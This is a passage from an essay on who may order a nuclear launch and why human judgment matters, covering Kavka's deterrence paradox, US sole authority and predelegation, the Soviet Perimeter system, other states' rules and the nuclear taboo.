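We usually expect people to answer to courts, voters or the families of the dead for their decisions. Sparrow says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death in war and why. After an all-out nuclear war, most of the relatives might be dead too, and there might be no working courts.

After a smaller attack, many people would be left to demand an account. If a state fired one weapon at a fleet, or launched one missile by mistake, investigators would want to know who gave the order and on what information. They could start with the person who approved the launch, even if that approval was nominal.

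Leaders who expect to answer for a decision also have a reason to take more care over it. The delegation experiments are consistent with this, since people cheated more when they could leave the details to a machine. But this motive is weakest in an all-out war, because a leader may not expect anyone to survive to hold them accountable.

Citizens can hold officials to account more reliably for decisions made in peacetime than for those made in a crisis. In peacetime, officials decide how much of the warning system to automate, whether to prepare for launch on warning and which strike options go in the president's black book. They have months to decide, access to experts and a real chance to say no. They can take responsibility for their decisions far more fully than a president who has just woken up, and legislators can question them before anything goes wrong.

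Some moral views apply even if nobody is left to judge the leader. Filler, following the philosopher Michael Walzer, holds that leaders who do terrible harm for good reasons remain morally burdened by it. Sparrow's argument from respect can work similarly. If we owe it to the victims that somebody takes their deaths seriously, a leader either does so at the time or does not, regardless of who survives. People who judge acts only by their consequences will not be persuaded. Those who accept this reasoning should want the leader to take ownership of the decision, because a leader can approve a recommendation without thinking about the victims.

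### Deciding in advance

Suppose a leader spends months studying a machine that will retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack, and then switches it on. The Soviet Perimeter system is the best-known real attempt at something similar. The leader understands the machine, could leave it off and has her own reasons for using it. She owns that choice more fully than a president owns the decision to approve a launch with three minutes left. If responsibility only requires a person to own some decision that leads to the launch, automatic retaliation meets that requirement.

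Whether this is enough depends on how a threat relates to the act it threatens. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a state that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only if it sincerely intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the moral reasons against doing so would be decisive.

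Most moral philosophers have assumed that it is wrong to intend a wrong act, even conditionally. A man who has resolved to kill his neighbor at the next insult is already guilty, even if the insult never comes. But in Kavka's case, the intention to retaliate prevents the disaster.

Suppose an attack would kill 50 million people, retaliation would kill another 50 million, and launching on a false alarm would start a war that killed 100 million.

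| Policy | Chance of attack | Chance of false launch | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat to retaliate | 10% | 0 | 5 million |
| Automatic retaliation with perfect sensors | 0.1% | 0 | 100,000 |
| Automatic retaliation with imperfect sensors | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1 million |
| A human who would never retaliate, though the enemy cannot be sure | 0.5% | 0 | 250,000 |

With perfect sensors, automatic retaliation leads to by far the fewest expected deaths, although each actual retaliation would kill 50 million people for nothing. With imperfect sensors, it leads to more expected deaths than a human decider whose intentions the enemy cannot read. If the enemy could read those intentions and the chance of attack rose to 3%, expected deaths under the human decider would be 1.5 million, and automatic retaliation would again lead to fewer.

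Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. He adds that a rational and good person could not form such an intention, because she knows she would have decisive reasons not to act on it. It might then be right for her to corrupt herself by trying to become vengeful enough to mean her threat to retaliate.

Kavka notes that strategists had already considered handing retaliation to vengeful people or to programmed machines, and he adds a third option, one's own corrupted future self. Using a machine is easier than corrupting oneself, because a leader can switch it on without becoming vengeful.

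David Lewis's *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) compares three responses to the paradox. Anthony Kenny thought it was wrong even to form the intention. On his view, a leader who switched on automatic retaliation for the same purpose would presumably also be doing wrong, and fully owning the choice would only make her more guilty. David Gauthier, writing more about rationality than morality, thought that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. If so, a human at the later moment would have nothing left to decide.

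Lewis, like Kavka, treats forming the intention and retaliating as separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. If they are correct, switching on the machine is a responsible act, but it does not replace the later decision. Once an attack has happened, whether to kill millions more people is a new moral question, and automatic retaliation leaves nobody to answer it.

Lewis also doubts that real nuclear deterrence fits the paradox. After an attack, a commander-in-chief would not know how much of the country had survived, what weapons the enemy had left or whether a counterattack might end the war. The commander could therefore never be certain that retaliation would serve only vengeance. For this reason, Lewis wants everyone in the chain of command to intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. He thinks that intention is frightening enough to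 deter an enemy. He writes that people who intend to retaliate regardless are a danger to mankind and should lose their posts. By the same standard, a state should switch off a machine that would retaliate regardless.

This is probably the best moral argument for having a human decide at the time of the launch and not only beforehand. It depends partly on the factual claim that a threat to do only what is right deters about as well as a threat of certain retaliation. Lewis was thinking of the Soviet leaders of the 1980s, whom he considered cautious. The claim would be less secure against a more reckless enemy.

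Lewis's argument also implies that the judgment belongs mainly to the commander-in-chief. Missile crews would know even less about what had happened, so Lewis thinks they would be right to obey an order to fire. The commander-in-chief needs enough time to make the judgment, which is a reason to ride out an attack. Launch on warning would leave only two or three minutes, so the argument counts against it even if nothing is automated.

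### Dignity and indiscriminate killing

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons concerns the victims. Its supporters think a human should at least recognize the victim as a person before deciding to kill, even if the attack is otherwise lawful and someone accepts the blame.

The dignity argument is hard to apply to a large nuclear strike. Sparrow argues that weapons of mass destruction already show a profound disrespect for individual lives, because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who lives and who dies. A president who orders the destruction of a city does not consider its residents individually, and neither would a machine. Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, writes in Roberts (2023), *Morality and Nuclear Weapons*, that deterrence holds an adversary's entire population hostage, and it does so with humans in control. If dignity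 rules out killing or threatening people in this way, it rules out such strikes and deterrence even when humans make the decisions.

The objection has more force for a limited strike. If a low-yield weapon were aimed at a warship far from any city, a person could consider who was on board and whether they had tried to surrender. The case for human judgment would be much the same as for a conventional missile.

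A defender could reply that a human's order is still less degrading than a machine's, even when the victims are anonymous, because a president can at least grasp that they are people. That may be true, but only if the president actually thinks about them, and a nominal final approval does not ensure that. Neither does requiring a human to take the last step before the deaths. In the American land-based force, two launch crews take that step by turning their keys with almost no idea why, and it is difficult to see how their involvement protects the dignity of anyone in the target city.

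## Law and institutional history on who may order a launch

Launch crews obey an order they cannot judge because they trust that the person who gave it had the right to give it. Supporters of the legitimacy reason think this right belongs to particular officeholders, even if someone or something else would decide better.

"Legitimacy" can mean at least three things. *Formal authorization* means that the right officeholder gives the order by the right procedure, which lawyers can check against statutes and directives. *Democratic control* means that citizens, directly or through the people they elect, have real influence over the decision and know enough to use it. *Justification to those affected* means that there are reasons for the launch that the people it would harm could reasonably accept. Most of those people would probably be foreigners who can't vote in the country that launched.

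A dictator's launch order could have full formal authorization under his country's law and still not qualify under either of the other two meanings. Legal texts and institutional records are good evidence of formal authorization, but judging whether an order meets the other two meanings also requires moral and political argument.

### How US presidents gained sole authority

The United States dropped two atomic bombs before it had a rule about who could order their use. On July 25, 1945, the Army sent General Carl Spaatz a directive to bomb one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more bombs as they became ready. The directive cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, but not of President Harry Truman. Knight-Boyle concludes that Truman may have broadly authorized the attack but did not give the final order.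 Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference". Truman could have stopped the bombing, so his role was more than nominal, but military planners had settled on Japan as the target before anyone briefed him.

In August 1945, Truman ordered the Army to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. He then signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the weapons from the Army to a commission of five civilians he appointed. The armed forces could have a bomb only if the president told the commission to deliver one.

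Civilian custody mattered because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of giving the military custody, and Truman refused. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, and he told a later meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it would wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Sole authority first became written policy that September, when the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, under which the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in a war "when he considers such decision to be required".

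The legal basis for the president's sole authority over nuclear use is weaker than its long history suggests. The White House announced in November 1950, during the Korean War, that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb's use, and a State Department paper made the same claim in 1951. But Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 covered only the transfer of weapons to the military, not their use. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war. Wellerstein thinks the legal arguments for sole authority came later, to justify an existing practice. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes the authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. John F. Kennedy was closer to Wellerstein's view when he said in 1962 that there was no logical reason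 for the president to have the decision, and that "history had given him this power".

If the president's power to order a launch comes from the Constitution, Congress may be unable to limit it by statute, but Congress has more room to act if the power comes from custom. Either way, every officer in the chain of command accepts that the president may order a launch, so such an order is formally authorized today.

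The purpose of the rule has changed more than its wording. Truman wanted to stop generals from using the bomb too readily, but Knight-Boyle observes that people now defend sole authority mainly because it allows a fast response.

### Permission given in advance

In the 1950s a Soviet attack on Washington could have killed everyone authorized to retaliate, and the communications for sending a launch order were poor. Dwight Eisenhower responded by giving subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, a practice called predelegation. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved the use of nuclear weapons against attacking bombers in 1956, broader guidelines in 1957, and instructions to the top commanders in late 1959.

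The instructions tried to keep the exception narrow. The text reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed a commander to act only if there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide, and only until the commander could reach one of them. Commanders also had to make sure they did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". A 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president. According to another National Security Archive account, Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass the authority further down, for example to the general commanding an army in Europe.

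A commander who followed these instructions would have been a human decider with formal authorization from the president. But Americans had not elected him and did not know that he might decide, so predelegation met the formal standard with almost no democratic control. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that even people writing top-secret studies of the command system could not discuss the instructions.

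Officials also saw practical dangers. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy kept the instructions in force anyway, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved a version he understood to be basically the same.

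The formal line of authority could also be unclear. A military aide's notes from a 1964 briefing record that if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice president, the power would be "in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency was vacant at the time, so the speaker of the House was next in the legal line of succession. Burr thinks officials were treating the president and Defense Secretary McNamara as a separate command authority. The arrangement was practical, but it would have given the power to an appointed official ahead of an elected one.

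The instructions, code-named "Furtherance", also included a nearly automatic rule: if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The rule applied even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing it so that commanders could order a limited response against the country that had attacked, and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson that the old rule "was dangerous", and Johnson approved the change the next day.

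Later presidents gradually reduced this authority. Knight-Boyle reports that the last formal permission, which let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons in air defense, apparently ended in 1992. By 1997 the Pentagon had also fitted submarine missiles with a control device that removed the crews' remaining technical ability to launch without outside authorization. She concludes that predelegation is over. The National Security Archive was less sure in 1998, and much of the record is still secret.

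### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* quotes him as having assumed there were "some sort of checks and balances" to stop one man from launching on a whim.

The Air Force took Hering out of the class. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) describes the two years of appeals that followed. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed some way to tell whether an order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered in an interview that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost his appeal, left the Air Force and became a truck driver. Decades later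 he said he would ask the question again.

A launch officer can use codes to verify that an order came from the president, but not that the president is sane or that the order is lawful. On the formal view, a president who has lost his judgment is still the president. The Twenty-fifth Amendment allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to transfer his powers to the vice president, but until they do, his orders have the same standing as before.

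Hering's question exposes a conflict between obeying legitimate authority and catching errors. The duty officers who rejected the computer alarms of 1979 and 1980 had the authority to assess warnings. Officers have no comparable authority over a president's order. Military law requires them to refuse unlawful orders but does not let them refuse a lawful order that they consider disastrous, even if they are right. In wartime, the penalty for refusing a lawful order can be death. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

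Senior officials have tried to create an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behavior, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a launch order. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the command system to call him if such an order came. But Milley told Congress later that year that he was in the "chain of communication" for nuclear orders, not the "chain of command". Knight-Boyle notes that officers did not have to follow either man's instruction.

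If someone like Schlesinger had stopped a mad order, he would have been taking a power that no law gave him. Many people would be glad he did, but a less scrupulous official could use the same method to block a justified order or seize control. Wellerstein asks people who count on the military to refuse a bad order why they don't make the veto official. He accepts that a soldier in a silo should not have it, but thinks the law should make clear who does, or that nobody does. He thinks leaving this to improvisation is perhaps the worst option, since nobody could predict what would happen except in the most obviously mad cases.

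### Arrangements in other countries

The American rule is one of several possibilities. The table follows Wellerstein's comparison from 2019, which relies partly on incomplete public information.

| State | Who gives the order | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Nobody's |
| Britain | Prime minister | Nobody's |
| France | President | An officer on the president's military staff, who holds half the codes |
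| Russia | President, defense minister or chief of the General Staff | At least one of the other two |
| China | Heads of two committees | Both must agree, but one man heads both |
| Israel | Prime minister | Defense minister, or another minister if the prime minister holds both posts |
| India and Pakistan | Prime minister, as head of a command body | Unclear |

It is also unclear whether the Russian president must always be one of the two, or whether the French officer could refuse in practice. China's rule is the most instructive because requiring two approvals adds no check if one person can hold both posts.

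The differences are greater when a leader might already be dead. Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The reported choices include retaliating, not retaliating, letting the commander decide, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

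The prime minister who writes these letters of last resort is the right officeholder to decide, has time to think, and can choose not to retaliate, but cannot know who will attack, why, or what will be left to protect. A letter that orders retaliation leaves the commander to decide only whether Britain's government still exists. A letter that tells the commander to use his judgment passes a political decision to an unelected officer. Citizens never learn what the prime minister chose, so they cannot hold him or her to account for it.

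Soviet leaders faced the same problem and in 1985 brought a system called Perimeter into service. It relied on people to launch, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), although Western writers often describe it as a machine that would retaliate by itself. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the military leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

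Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to humans. It resembled Eisenhower's predelegation, except that sensors helped determine whether the conditions for it had been met. The bunker officers would have had formal authorization, since the leadership had approved the arrangement, but much less information than the leaders they replaced. They might have refused to launch, and allowing for that may have been one purpose of including them. On a strict view of legitimacy, however, it is hard to say whether refusing would have been an exercise of their authority or a breach of it.

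North Korea's legislature adopted a law on nuclear forces in September 2022. As adopted, it gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. It does not specify whether a computer or an officer would carry out the plan. "Automatically" could mean only what it meant in the Furtherance instructions, that officers would follow a standing order.

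The North Korean law is a useful test because a legislature passed it and the government published it. No American president published his predelegation orders. But North Koreans cannot vote their leaders out or openly oppose the law, and publishing it serves mainly to warn foreign enemies that killing Kim would not prevent a strike.

### Guardians and monarchs

The political scientist Robert Dahl examined democratic control of nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985). Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, the ideal that Plato defended. Nuclear strategy looks like the best case for guardianship because the subject is technical and largely secret, mistakes could be catastrophic, and most citizens know little about it.

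Dahl replied that knowing how weapons work does not qualify anyone to decide what to risk with them. Whether to accept a higher chance of war to protect an ally is a moral question, and physicists and generals have no special training in it. Even the factual questions, such as how an enemy's leaders would respond to a threat, depend on judgments that experts cannot test. He also distinguished delegating authority from giving it away. Citizens can let experts make decisions as long as they keep final control and can take that authority back. He feared that Americans had already lost this control over nuclear weapons.

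His argument applies to a machine as well as to a general. An AI might assess radar data better than any analyst, but that would not entitle it to decide how many deaths to risk. The argument does not obviously favor a president with three minutes to decide, though, because someone who picks from options that specialists wrote in secret is already relying on guardians. Weiner writes in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that even presidents and members of Congress lack full access to the targeting plans. She argues that if deterrence depends partly on luck, a democracy should practice it only with the informed consent of its people.

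Dahl's remedy was to make citizens better informed, partly by having randomly chosen groups of them study a question at length with expert help. Such a group could examine launch on warning or predelegation. It could not meet during an attack, so his proposal would bring democratic control over launch policy but not over the decision to launch.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar, makes a more radical argument in *Thermonuclear Monarchy: Choosing between Democracy and Doom* (2014). To fight a conventional war, a leader needs legislators to vote for it and large numbers of soldiers to keep agreeing to fight. Scarry sees this dependence as a check that the population has on its rulers. With nuclear weapons, a president and a few crew members can kill millions before anyone else can object. She concludes that the weapons violate both the clause of the US Constitution that gives Congress the power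 to declare war and the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading military power across the whole population.

Her constitutional claims are open to challenge. Presidents have fought many wars without a declaration, and Congress last declared one in 1942. The Supreme Court treats the Second Amendment as protecting an individual's right to own a gun, which is far from her reading. Congress has also paid for the nuclear arsenal for some eighty years, although voting to own weapons is different from voting to use them. Her historical claim is also weaker than it looks, because conscript armies have often obeyed terrible orders. But her central point about numbers still holds, because a nuclear war can be fought without most of the people whose refusal could stop a conventional one.

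Scarry objects to concentrating the power to launch nuclear weapons in one person, so if she is right, the president's decision does not make a launch legitimate. She would dismantle the weapons. A reader who accepts her argument but expects the weapons to remain would want more people to have a say in a launch, and replacing launch crews with machines would give fewer people a say.

### The case for one decider

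As vice president, Dick Cheney defended sole authority by saying that a president need not check with anyone before launching, "because of the nature of the world we live in". His argument depends on how little time there is, since a president cannot wait for a vote in Congress if missiles will land in thirty minutes. People who defend sole authority rarely claim that presidents have unusually good judgment.

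Most critics accept this for a response to an attack in progress. But it does not justify letting a president start a nuclear war alone, when there may be days to consult. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, would also remove much of the time pressure by having the United States absorb an attack before responding.

A related defense is that requiring two approvals could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of the approvers or by counting on them to disagree. Wellerstein takes this seriously but suggests that authority could revert to one person if the others were out of reach. Critics could fairly ask who would decide, in a few chaotic minutes, that someone was out of reach.

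Some defenders of sole authority think that a decision this grave must be made by one person. Wellerstein traces the idea to Plato's comparison of the state to a ship that must have one captain, and remarks that Plato used it to argue for dictatorship. Others appeal to civilian control of the military, as Truman did. That is a good reason to exclude generals, but two civilians could share the authority and the military would still be under civilian control.

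The best democratic argument for sole authority is that the president is elected and most possible second approvers are not. Knight-Boyle objects on these grounds to giving the defense secretary a veto, and adds that a president who wanted no resistance could appoint a loyal secretary. But she also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. Elections also give voters only very indirect control over a launch decision, and voters may not survive to judge it.

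### Proposals to change the American rule

Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first since at least 1972, when Ron Dellums proposed requiring congressional authorization. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested requiring majority approval from a committee of congressional leaders. Neither proposal became law.

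The Congressional Research Service lists four proposals now before Congress. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike. A bill by Representative Scott Peters would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Another proposal would make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. H.R. 8902, the mildest, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war. None has become law, and any not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

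Experts outside Congress have proposed other second approvers. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would require consent from the next two officials in the presidential line of succession, usually the vice president and the House speaker. This answers the objection about unelected officials. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead have the defense secretary certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except during an enemy attack.

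All these rules require distinguishing a first strike from a response, which might be hard in a crisis. Wellerstein asks whether a single missile that failed in flight would free the president to retaliate without a check. He also doubts that Congress would ever authorize first use, so requiring its approval may amount to a ban. But members of Congress have sometimes been more warlike than presidents, and he notes that seeking their consent could itself set off a crisis. Knight-Boyle thinks sole authority may be the best available system, though she regards this as a condemnation of nuclear weapons rather than praise for the rule.

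The proposals would add people to the decision, and none of them concerns AI. The recent pledges of human control are only commitments to keep the people already involved.

### People with no vote

Britain briefly had a veto over American nuclear use. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent". The agreement did not survive the 1946 act. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked Truman in 1950 for a written promise to consult, Truman would say only that he hoped never to need the bomb and wanted to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements promised consultation with allies if time and circumstances allowed.

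Even close allies that hosted American bombers could not get a firm promise, and the people the missiles would hit have less influence still. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would require a state to consult its enemy's citizens before attacking them, which nobody proposes. A more modest version would require only that the decision rest on reasons those people could accept.

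The law of armed conflict comes closest to providing such reasons, since it requires attacks to be necessary, to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive harm. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that nuclear use would generally break this law, but it could not say whether nuclear use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president broke the tie.

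Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that an option that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, but that someone would have to show that it would save them. A Russian parent might reject this calculation entirely. It also leaves out people in neutral countries who would starve if smoke ruined their harvests.

Keeping a human in the decision does little to meet this standard, because whether the victims could accept the reasons for a strike depends on what those reasons are. Some strikes fail the standard no matter who orders them. A machine that could fire only at military targets, and only after a confirmed nuclear attack, might be easier to justify to the victims than a president with unlimited discretion.

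### A rule in place of a decision

Suppose Congress passed and the president signed a law under which a computer would launch a fixed response after confirming a certain number of nuclear explosions on American soil. American analysts have already proposed automated retaliation in some form. The computer would be carrying out a decision by people with authority, though it would have none itself. Governments often apply rules by machine. A speed camera can issue a fine without a legislator considering the case, and few people think that makes the fine illegitimate.

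Such a law might even have better democratic credentials than a president acting alone, because elected representatives would have debated it in public and a later Congress could repeal it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) complains that the focus on a human "in the loop" leads people to overlook human involvement earlier in the process. DiNapoli is writing about military AI in general, but the legitimacy reason is open to the same complaint, since the people who write a launch rule also exercise authority.

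A human decision at the moment of use still matters, because rules also apply to cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee or think about. Until 1968 the Furtherance instructions, which elected presidents had approved, would have had commanders destroy China in response to a Soviet accident. Once Johnson's advisers examined that case closely, none of them wanted it. A president deciding at the time could have refused to attack China, unlike a machine applying the rule. This benefit comes partly from better judgment, so it also belongs to the error-catching reason, but it concerns authority too, because it is doubtful that a strike no officeholder would have chosen expresses their will.

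Authority also has to stay with the people who hold office now. Under Dahl's distinction, a rule that today's president can suspend is a delegation. Once an attack begins, however, there may be no time to suspend it, in which case the president effectively no longer controls the decision. If a president or lawful successor survived the attack, automatic retaliation would take the decision away from the person with the clearest right to make it. If nobody in the line of succession survived, this objection would no longer apply, and the case for a human would have to rest on one of the other reasons.

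No court has settled the narrower question of whether a president may delegate launch authority to a machine at all, and a court would be unlikely to hear the case before a launch. The commanders to whom Eisenhower delegated authority had sworn an oath, were subject to military law and could have faced a court-martial for exceeding their instructions, none of which is true of software. Lawyers could reply that the software is a tool and that the president is delegating to the officers who operate it.

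Formal authorization requires only a nominal final approval. A president who reads out the code after four minutes with one screen and one option has given a valid order. The rule specifies who must approve a launch but requires no minimum time, second source of information or test of understanding. A 2024 White House framework forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. DiNapoli points out that this phrase sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement.

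Democratic control requires more than an elected president with a valid code. When the president decides in name only, the people who trained the software and wrote the strike option make most of the decision, and voters don't know who they are or what they assumed. Giving the president more time and more options would help. Congress would probably help more by questioning officials in peacetime about the warning system and the strike options, which it could do without changing who holds the launch codes.

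## Archives, surveys and war games on human restraint

A president with undisputed authority to order a launch can still be unwilling to give the order. The restraint reason depends on this unwillingness being more than a calculation of costs and benefits.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits this view but also simpler explanations. Leaders may have feared retaliation or found conventional bombs sufficient. If those were their only motives, a machine that calculated the consequences correctly would have held back too. The most useful evidence would be cases in which the people deciding thought nuclear use would be safe and effective but still refused.

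### Truman's order of August 1945

On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Groves wrote in a memo to the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready to use within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, recorded in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* presents the diary alongside the memo. Groves later claimed credit for the halt, though at the time he was doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

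Historians disagree about Truman's motive. Japan had offered a conditional surrender, and some believe Truman worried that another bomb would disrupt efforts to end the war (Wellerstein, 2020, *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs*). Yet on August 14, with Japan refusing to surrender unconditionally, he told the British ambassador "sadly" that he had "no alternative" but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo. Japan surrendered later that day, before he gave the order.

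Truman may not have understood until after Nagasaki what he had approved. In his journal on July 25, he wrote that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the bomb would not be aimed at women and children. Unlike most scholars, Wellerstein thinks Truman believed this. The second bombing probably surprised Truman too, because officers on the Pacific island of Tinian chose its date without consulting Washington. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) summarizes the book's conclusion that Truman's order to stop the atomic bombing was less an expression of regret than his first full recognition of what he had authorized. If so, Truman was capable of restraint in July but lacked the information that would have triggered it.

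### A taboo, a tradition or a calculation

Tannenwald (1999) makes the best-known case for a moral norm against nuclear use in *The Nuclear Taboo*. She defines the taboo as a shared belief about nuclear use, not the mere fact of non-use, and applies it only to first use.

She began with wars in which the enemy had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Fear of retaliation explains these cases poorly, although some American officials worried that nuclear use in Vietnam would draw in the Soviet Union.

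One story from the Vietnam War comes close to the kind of evidence needed to support the restraint reason. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND research institute, described several imaginary weapons to planners at the State Department. In one of them, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. The planners unanimously opposed it, even when Cohen moved the imagined explosion to the United States. He concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects. Cohen favored such weapons and told the story years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent an audience that ignored his best argument.

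Senior officials at the time held similar views. Defense Secretary McNamara said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, which contradicted official policy. At a conference in 1997, he insisted that using them in Vietnam would have been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable.

Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, developed Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that Nixon would have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly. The taboo restrained him because other people held it, including voters and members of his own government.

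Skeptics reply that the United States had plenty of conventional bombs and did not need nuclear ones. Tannenwald accepts this for the 1991 war but asks why officials treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. Her question is fair, but it makes the taboo hard to disprove, because almost any preference for conventional weapons can count as evidence of stigma.

In *Taboo or tradition*, Paul (2010) prefers to call non-use a tradition, which is a weaker restraint than a taboo. People do not discuss breaking a real taboo, he argues, but nuclear-armed states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in several crises. Leaders deter themselves because they know how horrible the effects would be and expect their reputations to suffer. Such a tradition can change with circumstances, and Paul worried that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all widened the conditions under which they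 might use nuclear weapons.

Both accounts allow for human restraint, but only Tannenwald's gives it a firm moral basis. On Paul's account, a leader who expected little damage to the country's reputation would have much less reason to hold back. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares the norm against nuclear use with the earlier norm against strategic bombing, which broke down during the Second World War, and concludes that the nuclear norm is more fragile than most analysts think.

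Compassion could even favor a nuclear strike. IGCC's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* describes how the taboo could conflict with the argument that a small, precise nuclear weapon would kill fewer people than conventional fighting. A few analysts made that argument in 1991. It might persuade a leader who cared only about reducing deaths, but it would not persuade one who thought nuclear use was simply wrong. Tannenwald also points out that the taboo can make other destruction look acceptable. In 1991, American forces avoided nuclear weapons but wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, causing many civilians to die of disease and hunger.

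### War games with senior officials

Archives rarely record why officials decided against nuclear use, and memoirs are often self-serving. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button* (Pauly, 2018) therefore examines the declassified records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior American officials and officers played out imaginary crises. After each game, the players discussed the reasons for their choices.

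Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often each reason for avoiding nuclear use appears in Pauly's records. A single game could include several reasons.

| Reason | What the players meant | Games in which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate or the war might escalate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work well | 9 |
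| Reputation | Other countries or the public would condemn the attack | 8 |
| Ethics | Nuclear use would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Nuclear use would make later use more likely | 1 |

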